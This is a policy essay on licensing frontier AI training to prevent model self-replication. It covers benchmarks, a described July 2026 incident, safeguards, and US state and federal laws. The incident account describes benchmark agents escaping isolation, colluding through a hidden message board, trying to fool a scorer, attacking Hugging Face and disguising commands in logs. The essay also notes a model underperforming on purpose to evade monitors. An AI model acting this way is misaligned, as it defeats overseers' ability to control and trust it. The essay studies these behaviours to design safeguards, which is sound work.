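A regulator can enforce a licence condition only if an examiner can tell whether the company has met it. A condition that "the model must not be able to replicate itself" gives an examiner nothing definite to measure. Researchers have made this ability easier to test by dividing replication into four steps. The model has to obtain resources such as money and computing power, obtain a copy of its weights, get that copy running on another machine, and keep it running when people try to remove it.

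The division also helps whoever drafts the licence, because a company controls some steps much better than others. It can guard the weights and limit what the model can reach from the data centre, but it can do very little about a copy already running on a stranger's computer.

### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks covering the four steps. Tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The model attempts each task separately, so the results do not show whether it could do them all in a row.

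According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single tries would also pass 50 percent over ten.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks models' success on 11 of the task groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy on a machine and keeping access to it. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to complete the whole process outside the laboratory, because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would take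 many actions in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in 2024 that AI systems could already set up running copies of themselves without human help. That study is now mainly of historical interest, because its systems copied themselves to machines they could already use. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that built on the Fudan work, also required the copy to persist. It found that models had trouble retaining context and making decisions when several agents worked together.

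The strongest published evidence on the whole process of self-replication is the May 2026 experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent had to break into a second machine, install a model there and get it to answer requests. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Release | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
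| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures overstate the danger in some ways. The researchers told the agents to replicate, and the target machines were easy to break into, each with a single weakness and no further defences. The Claude and GPT models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely available Chinese model, Qwen, instead. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether agents could steal well-guarded weights, pay for computing power or survive an attempt at removal.

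The open models did copy their own weights. One small enough to run on a single chip succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. In a separate demonstration, after a single initial instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

A model's ability to replicate is also different from its tendency to do so without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of tendency in which an agent looks after a service while an automated process keeps scaling it down, to see whether the agent replicates under that pressure. An examiner needs to test both, because ability matters even in a model with no such tendency if a thief could steal it and tell it to replicate.

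Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious about this evidence. They graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and called the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative", the weakest grade on their scale, because the two studies they had on it conflicted. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. They also suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. For example, nobody can responsibly put a model on the open internet to see whether it spreads. A licence therefore has to rely on indirect evidence and leave a margin for error.

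Voluntary company rules now do less to guard against self-replication than they once did. Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it from those thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer delays a release. A licence condition would restore the check that both companies removed.

### What happened in July 2026

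The most serious real case so far began in early July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered how to leave messages in a shared service for installing software. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

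About 95 percent of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

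The incident is strong evidence about the first step of replication, obtaining resources. Nobody had told the agents to leave their test environment, but they reached the internet, took over a workspace that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal, and used it as a base for the attack. They then spread through Hugging Face's servers, which had real defences. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although agents recognized that this was outside their task.

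On the known facts, the Hugging Face incident was not a case of self-replication. OpenAI had launched the agents, so they had not created one another. None of METR's core findings concerns an agent copying its own weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists credentials, private data and control of servers among what the agents obtained, but not model weights. Early on July 12 a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack faded. If copies had been running independently on other people's machines, ending those runs would not have stopped the copies.

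METR examined events only up to July 13. By July 19 the agents had gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, but METR's investigation did not cover this access.

The incident makes some earlier reassurance look dated. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that loss of control would require a model to combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, and that current systems could not do this reliably. Five months later, the agents in the incident combined several of these abilities for days. They also overcame one of the obstacles found with SOCK, since they divided up work and assigned tasks to each other, though not always smoothly.

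### What nobody knows before training

When a regulator decides whether to allow a run, nobody can tell it whether the finished model will be able to replicate. The Claude results show how far off a forecast can be. Someone who had only the first two results, 6 percent in May 2025 and 16 percent in November, could have predicted about 22 percent for February 2026 by extending the trend in a straight line, or about 28 percent by assuming a constant rate of growth. The actual figure was 81 percent. Although the samples are small, sampling error can't explain a gap of that size.

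Developers are surprised by their models' abilities too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* describes how a few days of internal tests on Astra, then an upcoming model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. The company learned this from a model that already existed, and an official reading the plans for the training run would hardly have predicted it better.

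A single permission at the start would therefore force the regulator to guess. A staged licence avoids this because each approval lasts only until the next hold point.

OpenAI's response to the incident shows that a company can stop training and wait for evidence. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff looked for evidence of safe behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledged significant cost and delay. Unlike a company under a licence, it decided for itself when to stop and what evidence would be enough.

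### Four hold points

A staged licence against replication could work as follows, once a run is large enough to need one.

| Hold point | Evidence from the company | Main conditions for continuing | If the evidence is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test results for its previous model, forecasts for the new one, and an independent check of security | Weight protection, isolation and shutdown equipment already working | The run does not start |
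| During training | Results for each of the four steps, compared with the forecasts | Stronger security if results exceed the forecast | The run pauses |
| Before internal use | Full tests with the tools that staff will give the model | Few users at first, limited permissions and constant monitoring | The model stays in isolated testing |
| Before release | Tests by the regulator's examiners and a record of incidents | Monitored access through the company, or a strict capability limit for published weights | The regulator refuses or restricts release |

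Before training, the company should give its forecast as a range, and the regulator should set security requirements for the top of that range. A company that predicts a success rate of between 10 and 60 percent on a standard replication test would have to meet the requirements for 60 percent. It could ask for lighter conditions later if the model turned out weaker. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that chose to start the run.

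The licence should require tests at fixed intervals during post-training, as well as a stop after pre-training. OpenAI traced the first unauthorized message between agents to a training run on May 12, and found that severe cases became more common as one reinforcement learning run went on. Monthly tests might be reasonable, with an earlier one whenever the company adds a large new set of hacking or software tasks.

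The licence needs to define the hold point before internal use carefully, because the July agents were taking part in a safety evaluation. A company could truthfully have said that nobody was using the research model for work yet. The isolation and monitoring conditions therefore have to apply from the first test in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI now has something close to this third hold point. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use them widely as coding agents. It also encrypted the model's checkpoints and paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards. A regulator could turn these measures into licence terms that would be familiar to a leading developer, although a smaller company might find them expensive.

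Before release, examiners should test groups of agents as well as single ones. METR thought that the July agents reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a very long time. Some volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but would inform the rest. A model that failed every replication test alone might pass when a hundred copies could share what they learned.

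The tests should also include tasks with no legitimate solution, because a model that behaves well on tasks it can solve may still misbehave on tasks it can't. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### The terms of the licence

Several conditions have to apply at every stage, and the July incident gives a fairly good idea of how to word them.

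The condition on weights should cover unfinished checkpoints as well as the final model. It could require encryption, a short list of people with access, and a cap on the amount of data that can leave the site each day. The cap works because weights are large files. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1,000 gigabytes. If no more than 10 gigabytes could leave the site each day, copying it out would take 100 days. A distilled model of 30 gigabytes would take three days, so smaller models need a lower cap.

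Limits on outside computing are easy to get wrong. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of the agents' environments but let them install software through an internal service that had internet access. The agents used that service to send requests to outside systems. A condition of "no internet access during tests" might have appeared to be met. The licence should cover anything the model can reach through any chain of other systems, and should forbid giving the model payment details or credentials for outside computers without specific approval. The company should also have to let a capable model try to escape its isolation under supervision, because OpenAI had tested and validated its isolation and the agents still got through by combining previously unknown flaws.

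A shutdown condition needs a time limit. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The open model that spread across three countries took about 54 minutes to copy itself to each new machine, so a 30-minute limit would probably have stopped it before the first copy was working. But the 30 minutes start only when somebody receives an alert, and the alert that exposed the July agents came on July 19, 11 days after they set up their message board.

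Any shutdown condition must therefore include monitoring. OpenAI had systems that could read the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them during these evaluations. When it later ran its current system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The licence should require such monitoring whenever a model can use tools, including during tests.

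The company must also keep a log that the model cannot alter. The July agents developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and about 7 percent of those whose transcripts METR examined had used it. All the cases METR found were small trials, but an inspector who relied on records the model could alter could miss a more skilful attempt.

The licence should require an incident report when a specified, observable event occurs, even if no harm has been proven. One of OpenAI's teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. After the agents' heavy use caused an outage on July 4, the security team fixed the faults it had found and let the tests resume. The people in charge did not know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A duty to report within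 24 hours any unplanned contact between a model and an outside system would have applied in May. The licence could also require the company to get the regulator's consent before restarting the affected run.

The report should list the countries where the affected computers are, if the company knows, so that the home government can warn the other states. It should also trigger a duty to preserve evidence. METR's investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Deactivating and encrypting a dangerous model is sensible, but the company should keep it in a form that investigators can run safely.

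### From test results to a threshold

Suppose the hypothetical company has finished training and wants to begin internal use. Examiners test its model on the four steps. It obtains resources in 90 percent of attempts, obtains the weights in 80 percent, gets a copy running in 50 percent, and keeps the copy running in 60 percent. If success at each step is independent of the others, the chance of completing all four in one attempt is:

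0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 percent

The average of the four scores is 70 percent, more than three times as high. A headline figure such as the 60 percent in the Institute's trend data is also an average over separate tasks, so it does not measure the chance that a model will replicate.

A model may get more than one attempt. The chance that all of ten independent attempts fail is 0.784 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 9 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

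1 − 0.784¹⁰ ≈ 0.91, or about 91 percent

One success may be enough, because the first copy can make others. This model would pass a threshold that allowed a success rate of up to 25 percent per attempt, even though it would probably replicate at least once in ten attempts.

Assuming that the steps are independent is convenient but probably wrong. A model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. The success rate for the whole process could be as high as 50 percent, the rate for the hardest step, if the same attempts tended to succeed at every step, or as low as zero if attempts that succeeded at one step tended to fail at another. Repeated attempts are also linked, because they may all fail for the same reason or, as in July, one agent may tell the others what worked. Examiners should therefore test the whole process as well as the steps, and use the step results mainly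 to find where a safeguard would help most.

Now suppose that a different model fails all 100 trials. Its true success rate could still be above zero, with an upper limit of about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit.

| Clean trials | Highest success rate still consistent with them | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attempts at that rate |
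|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

In the experiment with Claude and GPT models, GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of its attempts, which left an upper limit of about 3.5 percent on its success rate. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its attempts. A clean record is evidence about the model the examiners tested, with the tools they gave it, but very weak evidence about its successor. Models may also recognize a test and hold back. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

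A better threshold would limit the chance that a model succeeds at least once in the attempts it could make before someone stopped it. Suppose the regulator wants that chance to be below 5 percent. If monitoring would reliably stop the model after ten attempts, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.5 percent, and the company would need 585 trials in a row without a success to show this. If 1,200 agents could each make an attempt before anyone noticed, the company would need about 70,000. Running 585 trials is demanding but possible for a large developer, while 70,000 is out of reach, at least for realistic tests that take an hour or more each.

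The company can therefore qualify for an easier test by improving its monitoring. This seems fair, because a model is more dangerous when nobody is watching it than when it is closely supervised.

### Limits on capability and duties of protection

The drafter can choose from two kinds of condition. A capability condition limits what the model can do, for instance by setting a maximum success rate on a replication test. A safeguard condition requires the company to take precautions with the model, such as encrypting the weights or monitoring every test.

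Capability conditions are closely tied to the danger and do not depend on the company's promises. They are the only kind that still limits the danger after a model is stolen, when the company's safeguards no longer apply. But a strict limit would probably block most new frontier models, since Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded in 81 percent of attempts against easy targets. Like a ban on the ability itself, it would also rule out many useful models, and it cannot apply before training.

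Safeguard conditions can take effect before training, and an inspector can check them against equipment and records. In the worked example, better protection might reduce the model's chance of obtaining its weights from 80 percent to 1 percent. The chance of completing all four steps would then fall from 22 percent to 0.27 percent per attempt. The chance of at least one success would be under 3 percent over ten attempts but about 96 percent over 1,200, so even very good protection for the weights is not enough without monitoring.

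A company can follow every instruction in a licence and still have a system that fails, as OpenAI's validated isolation did. A detailed list of measures also goes out of date as models improve. The licence should therefore state the result that each safeguard must achieve, such as stopping a test model from reaching any outside computer, and require the company to show that the safeguard still achieves it with each stronger model. Botnia's permit combined limits and required techniques in much the same way.

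Before training and during internal use, the licence should rely mainly on safeguards, and their required strength should depend on the results of the capability tests. A model that cannot get a copy running even with good tools might need only basic isolation. The model in the worked example would need the full set of safeguards, and its developer would have to prove that monitoring could stop it within a few attempts.

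Once the weights are published, the company's monitoring and shutdown equipment no longer help, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals. The model also no longer has to obtain its weights, so that step's success rate rises to 100 percent. This raises the example model's chance of completing the process from 22 to 27 percent per attempt, and there is no limit on the number of attempts. The regulator could let the company use this model internally and sell monitored access to it, but should refuse permission to publish the weights.

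## Whether audits, disclosure and emergency powers could replace a licence

A licence with four hold points would be demanding for both the company and the regulator. Three US states already have lighter laws for frontier developers, and a bill in Congress would let the government switch off a dangerous model. Because a country may largely choose how it prevents harm, it could argue that such measures make a licence unnecessary.

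That argument works only if the lighter tools prevent as much harm as a licence would. We can test each tool by asking whether the government learns of a training run in time, whether it can stop the run, whether it gets evidence from anyone except the developer, and whether the rule still protects people if the developer is mistaken or lying.

### What three US states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

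All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. The framework must address the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use.

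| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 for filing and incident reports, 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Filing before training | None | A statement about the company | A statement about the company |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
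| Highest fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three gives officials a power to halt a training run.

New York and Illinois require a filing that resembles a training licence, but neither state's law gives officials a ground for refusing it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same wording. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not mention any planned run. Once a company has filed and paid its share of the costs, it can start as many runs as it likes.

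The filing rule also has gaps. A company with little revenue does not have to file, however large its run. A large company that trained its model in Texas might not have to file in New York until it offered the model there. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, which comes to $90,000 for a 90-day run that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

New York might be able to close part of this gap without a new statute. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the state has some power to make rules under the act. The office could try to require the statement to include the size, start date and security plan of each training run. A developer would probably reply that the legislature meant only information about the company, since the act lists nothing else. If the office won that dispute, New York would have a notification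 system for training runs.

The reporting rules are weakest for models that copy themselves. All three laws treat the theft or escape of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a model copied itself to a server abroad and nobody was hurt, the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state might therefore never learn of the first copy, even though a warning would be most useful then.

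The states have also only begun to build the offices they need. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office in September, about three months before enforcement was due to start (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

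The laws also may not survive. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California statutes as possible prime targets. The United States could cite these laws abroad as part of its "appropriate rules", but doing so would be awkward while its own lawyers were challenging them at home.

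### What an audit can find

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure.

Whether a developer kept its own commitments is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to train, and an auditor will find few violations if those commitments are vague. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the framework that the developer xAI published under California's law as bare-bones, with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company reduces risk.

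Bullock also expects audits to become less rigorous, because companies choose and pay their auditors, and auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. He thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed but doubts that a state government can run a demanding technical programme for companies based elsewhere. The act gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed audit standards.

Even a very good yearly audit can miss a training run, because a three-month run can begin and end between two audits. Audits are better suited to things that stay the same from one run to the next, such as staff vetting and data centre security.

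### Liability as a reason for care

Under liability rules, a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful before training starts, even if the government does not know about the run.

US negligence law can demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in *Catastrophic Liability* about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a developer to a high standard for securing model weights, even if its competitors were careless. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer with inadequate security would be liable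 for the harm if a thief stole its model and told it to replicate.

Liability works badly when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a $200 million security upgrade would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The upgrade reduces the expected harm by:

0.008 × $100 billion = $800 million

The $200 million precaution is worth buying. But if the company could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution would reduce what it expects to pay in damages by just $80 million, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to spend the money. Compulsory insurance would help, if an insurer would cover the risk.

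The United States has faced this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has capped operators' liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm itself. The government also requires reactors to have licences and has never relied on lawsuits alone to prevent a meltdown.

Victims abroad would face further obstacles. A hospital in Brazil, for example, would have to trace the damage to a particular model, find a court that could hear the case, and prove what the developer should have done differently.

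### The AI Kill Switch Act

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the most expensive models to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users or shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, and disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

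A company can ask the secretary to reconsider the order, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. If the secretary does nothing, the company therefore remains restricted, as it would if a regulator did not act on its licence application.

The bill also covers replication better than the state laws do, because its definition of loss of control includes a model gaining access to its own weights without authorization, whether or not anyone is hurt.

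However, the secretary can issue an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". The secretary therefore cannot issue one against a run that has not begun, unless an earlier incident involving the same company could justify it. The listed actions all concern models in use, and the bill does not mention training, but the secretary could perhaps order a company to stop training as a proportionate response to an incident.

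As drafted, the bill might not have covered most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, even though it seems designed for that kind of incident. It excludes most conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a benchmark test when they broke out. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents were attacking another company. But the bill also applies only to technology that a company offers to third parties, and nearly all the agents were instances of an internal research model. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule.

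An emergency order might also come too late. The secretary must consult two other senior officials before issuing one, and by then a model might have copied itself to computers that the developer's switch does not control.

An emergency power would be a much better substitute for a licence if officials could use it against a foreseeable danger, before any incident. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly provides for this. But officials still have to know about a training run before they can stop it.

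### The tools against the four tests

| Tool | Does the state learn of the run in time? | Can it stop the run? | Is the evidence independent? | Does it work if the developer is wrong or dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Yes, if the company applies | Yes | If officials inspect | Well against mistakes, poorly against a secret run |
| Safety framework and model reports | No | No | No | No |
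| State filing about the company | It knows the company but not the run | No | No | No |
| Yearly audit | Only by chance | No | Partly, since the company pays | Better against mistakes than lies |
| Liability | No | No | Only in court, after the harm | Only up to what the company can pay |
| Kill Switch Act order | No | Only after an incident | Yes, through inspections after the order | Only if someone detects the incident |
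| Advance notice of each run, with a power to stop it | Yes, if the company files | Yes, if officials act in time | If officials inspect | Much like a licence |

Framework reports, company filings, yearly audits, liability and the Kill Switch Act could not together replace a licence, because the government could not rely on any of them to learn that a particular run is about to start. Requiring advance notice would give it that information. Notice differs from a licence mainly in what happens when officials are slow or unsure, so the choice between them depends on whether covering those cases justifies the burdens of licensing.

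### Competition and open research

A licensing agency would need people who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Those companies might later hire the agency's officials. They would also help write the standards, and would favour rules they already met. The agency could then reassure the public without protecting it, while keeping new competitors out.

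Lighter tools also carry a risk of capture. In *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting before release, Sexton (2026) warns that auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. An official who must publish reasons and defend them in court is probably harder to capture than an auditor who needs the company to renew a contract. Still, a captured licensing agency does more damage than a captured auditor, because it can deny licences to rivals.

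Politicians could misuse a licence too. Sexton concedes that giving an agency authority over releases would let the White House interfere, as he thinks may have happened when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. He replies that the government already has a veto in practice, and that a statute with fixed criteria would make that veto more predictable. His reply is persuasive for release but weaker for training, where the government does not yet exercise such a veto.

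Licensing could also concentrate the market through its fixed costs. A $10 million application would add 2 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run but 50 percent to that of a $20 million one. A high compute threshold solves most of this problem, because only rich companies cross it. But replication is a reason to lower the threshold, because the open model that spread across several countries was small enough to run on a single chip. A training licence that covered models of that size would apply to many start-ups and universities. A sensible licensing scheme would exempt small models, even though this would leave some models uncontrolled.

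Open research has the best claim to an exception. Outside scientists depend on models whose weights they can download, and the May 2026 replication experiment used one. If a regulator refused publication too readily, knowledge about dangerous behaviour would stay inside the companies with the most reason to play it down. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges, but such an exemption does not help a researcher studying a model that nobody may publish. The regulator could limit refusals to models that pass a replication test and require companies to give outside researchers supervised access, though some research would still become slower or impossible.

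### Delay and weak knowledge

New models appear every few months, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years before the agency approved it. Waiting also costs AI developers money. If a $10 billion cluster of chips lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $7 million, and a 60-day wait about $410 million. Patients and scientists who would have benefited from the model also go without it during the wait.

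A company can reduce the loss by applying while it is still preparing its data, and by using the chips for other work. The legislature can also set a deadline, but it must then decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval turns the licence into a notification system, while automatic refusal still lets an overworked agency block a harmless run. Giving the agency enough staff helps most.

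The answer therefore depends partly on funding. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. Suppose CAISI had to examine about 15 frontier models a year, which is close to Kumar and Manning's estimate for a threshold that moves with the frontier. Its whole current budget would allow $1 million per model, while $100 million would allow nearly $7 million.

More money would not settle the science. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of US drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval suits frontier AI poorly in several respects. A general-purpose model is harder to define as a product than a drug is, and the harm it might do is deeply uncertain.

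Audits, disclosure and emergency powers are lighter tools than a licence, but they depend on the same missing knowledge. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2024) question whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. An auditor cannot certify a safeguard that nobody knows how to test, and officials must recognise a danger before they can order a timely halt.

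*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It therefore recommends starting with broad principles and close supervision, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. A licence can follow this pattern. The company would have to show how it will protect the weights, and officials would have to judge only whether the evidence was convincing. This approach works better for security than for forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

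### Relocation abroad

A strict licensing law could lead a company to train in a less careful country that doesn't require a licence. The country with the law would lose jobs, tax revenue and the ability to monitor the run, and its people would be no safer, since a model that replicates over the internet can still reach them from abroad.

Moving a frontier run is harder than moving a company's registered office, because the developer needs a very large data centre, a great deal of power, tens of thousands of advanced chips and staff willing to relocate. The home country can also make access to its market depend on how the company trained the model, wherever the training took place. Sexton would apply compulsory vetting to any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States.

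These measures would deter a company that depends on American customers, but they would have little effect on a foreign government or a company that wanted the model for internal use. A duty to notify officials or admit inspectors could also drive companies away, so the risk of relocation is a much better argument for international agreement than for having no rule at all.

### Prior restraint in the United States

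American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks or publishes. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that computer source code could be protected speech and that export licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the decision for rehearing, so it is not binding, but developers have an obvious argument that the same reasoning covers model weights. Weights are also information in a file, and publishing them looks much like publishing code.

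The free-speech argument is strongest against requiring a licence to publish weights. Training is further from speech because it consists largely of running chips in a data centre, and requiring a company to encrypt its weights does not restrict what anyone may say. A government could more easily defend a training licence that covered physical and computer security and did not ask officials to approve the training data or the opinions a model might express.

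If a court did treat training as speech, the licence would need strict safeguards. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly and go to court to keep a film off the screen. A training licence on those terms would come close to a requirement to give advance notice, combined with a power to stop the run, because the run could go ahead unless officials promptly persuaded a judge to block it. The United States would still have to choose a lawful method that worked, because it could not use its constitution as an excuse for doing nothing, any more than Britain could in the Alabama arbitration.

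### A combination that could match a licence

Under the best substitute, a company would notify the government of each large run, perhaps 90 days ahead, and submit the evidence that a staged licence would require at its first hold point. Inspectors chosen and paid by the government would then visit the site. Officials could stop or change the run because of a foreseeable danger, without waiting for an incident. The company would also have to pause for tests during training and before internal use. Liability and a shutdown power would remain in reserve.

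With enough inspectors, this would give nearly the same protection as a licence. The difference appears when there are too few. Suppose companies plan 15 runs in a year and officials can examine only 12 in time. Under a licence, three runs wait. Under the notice system, three start without a check. If each of those three had an independent 5 percent chance of a serious security failure, the chance of at least one would be:

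1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percent

For most runs, a government might accept that risk to avoid delay. The risk is much harder to accept when the company's previous model can already replicate, because one stolen or escaped copy may be enough to cause harm. The law could forbid such a company to start a run until an inspector has confirmed that the weight protection, isolation and shutdown equipment work. Because the run could not begin without an official's approval, this rule would be a training licence limited to security, even if the legislature called it an inspection rule.

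A lighter system can therefore replace a general training licence, but it probably needs to include this narrow licence to guard against replication. The narrow licence would not be rare. In tests, Claude and GPT models have already set up working copies of another model on poorly defended machines, so a cautious government would require the licence for the next training runs at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

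## Judging enforcement and deciding whether a state is in breach

The Pulp Mills formula requires vigilance in enforcing rules as well as the rules themselves, so a licensing law that nobody enforces meets only half of it. A foreign ministry that wants to know whether another government supervises its AI developers can read the statute, but it also has to look for evidence of enforcement, such as people hired, sites visited and applications refused.

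### Signs of vigilance

| Sign | What an assessor could ask for | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified staff | The number of examiners who can test a frontier model themselves | Some may be on loan from the developers |
| Access | Whether examiners can use the model and the computing records without the company's help | Voluntary access can end when it matters most |
| Inspections | Dates, sites and the share of visits made without warning | A company can prepare for a visit it expects |
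| Decisions on time | The share of applications that an official decided before the deadline | Automatic approvals may count as decisions |
| Refusals | Applications refused, withdrawn or changed at the regulator's request | Weak applicants may have dropped out early |
| Penalties | Fines collected, compared with the cost of a run | A high maximum fine means little if nobody has paid one |
| Withdrawn licences | Suspensions, and the time between violation and suspension | A young regulator may not have needed any |

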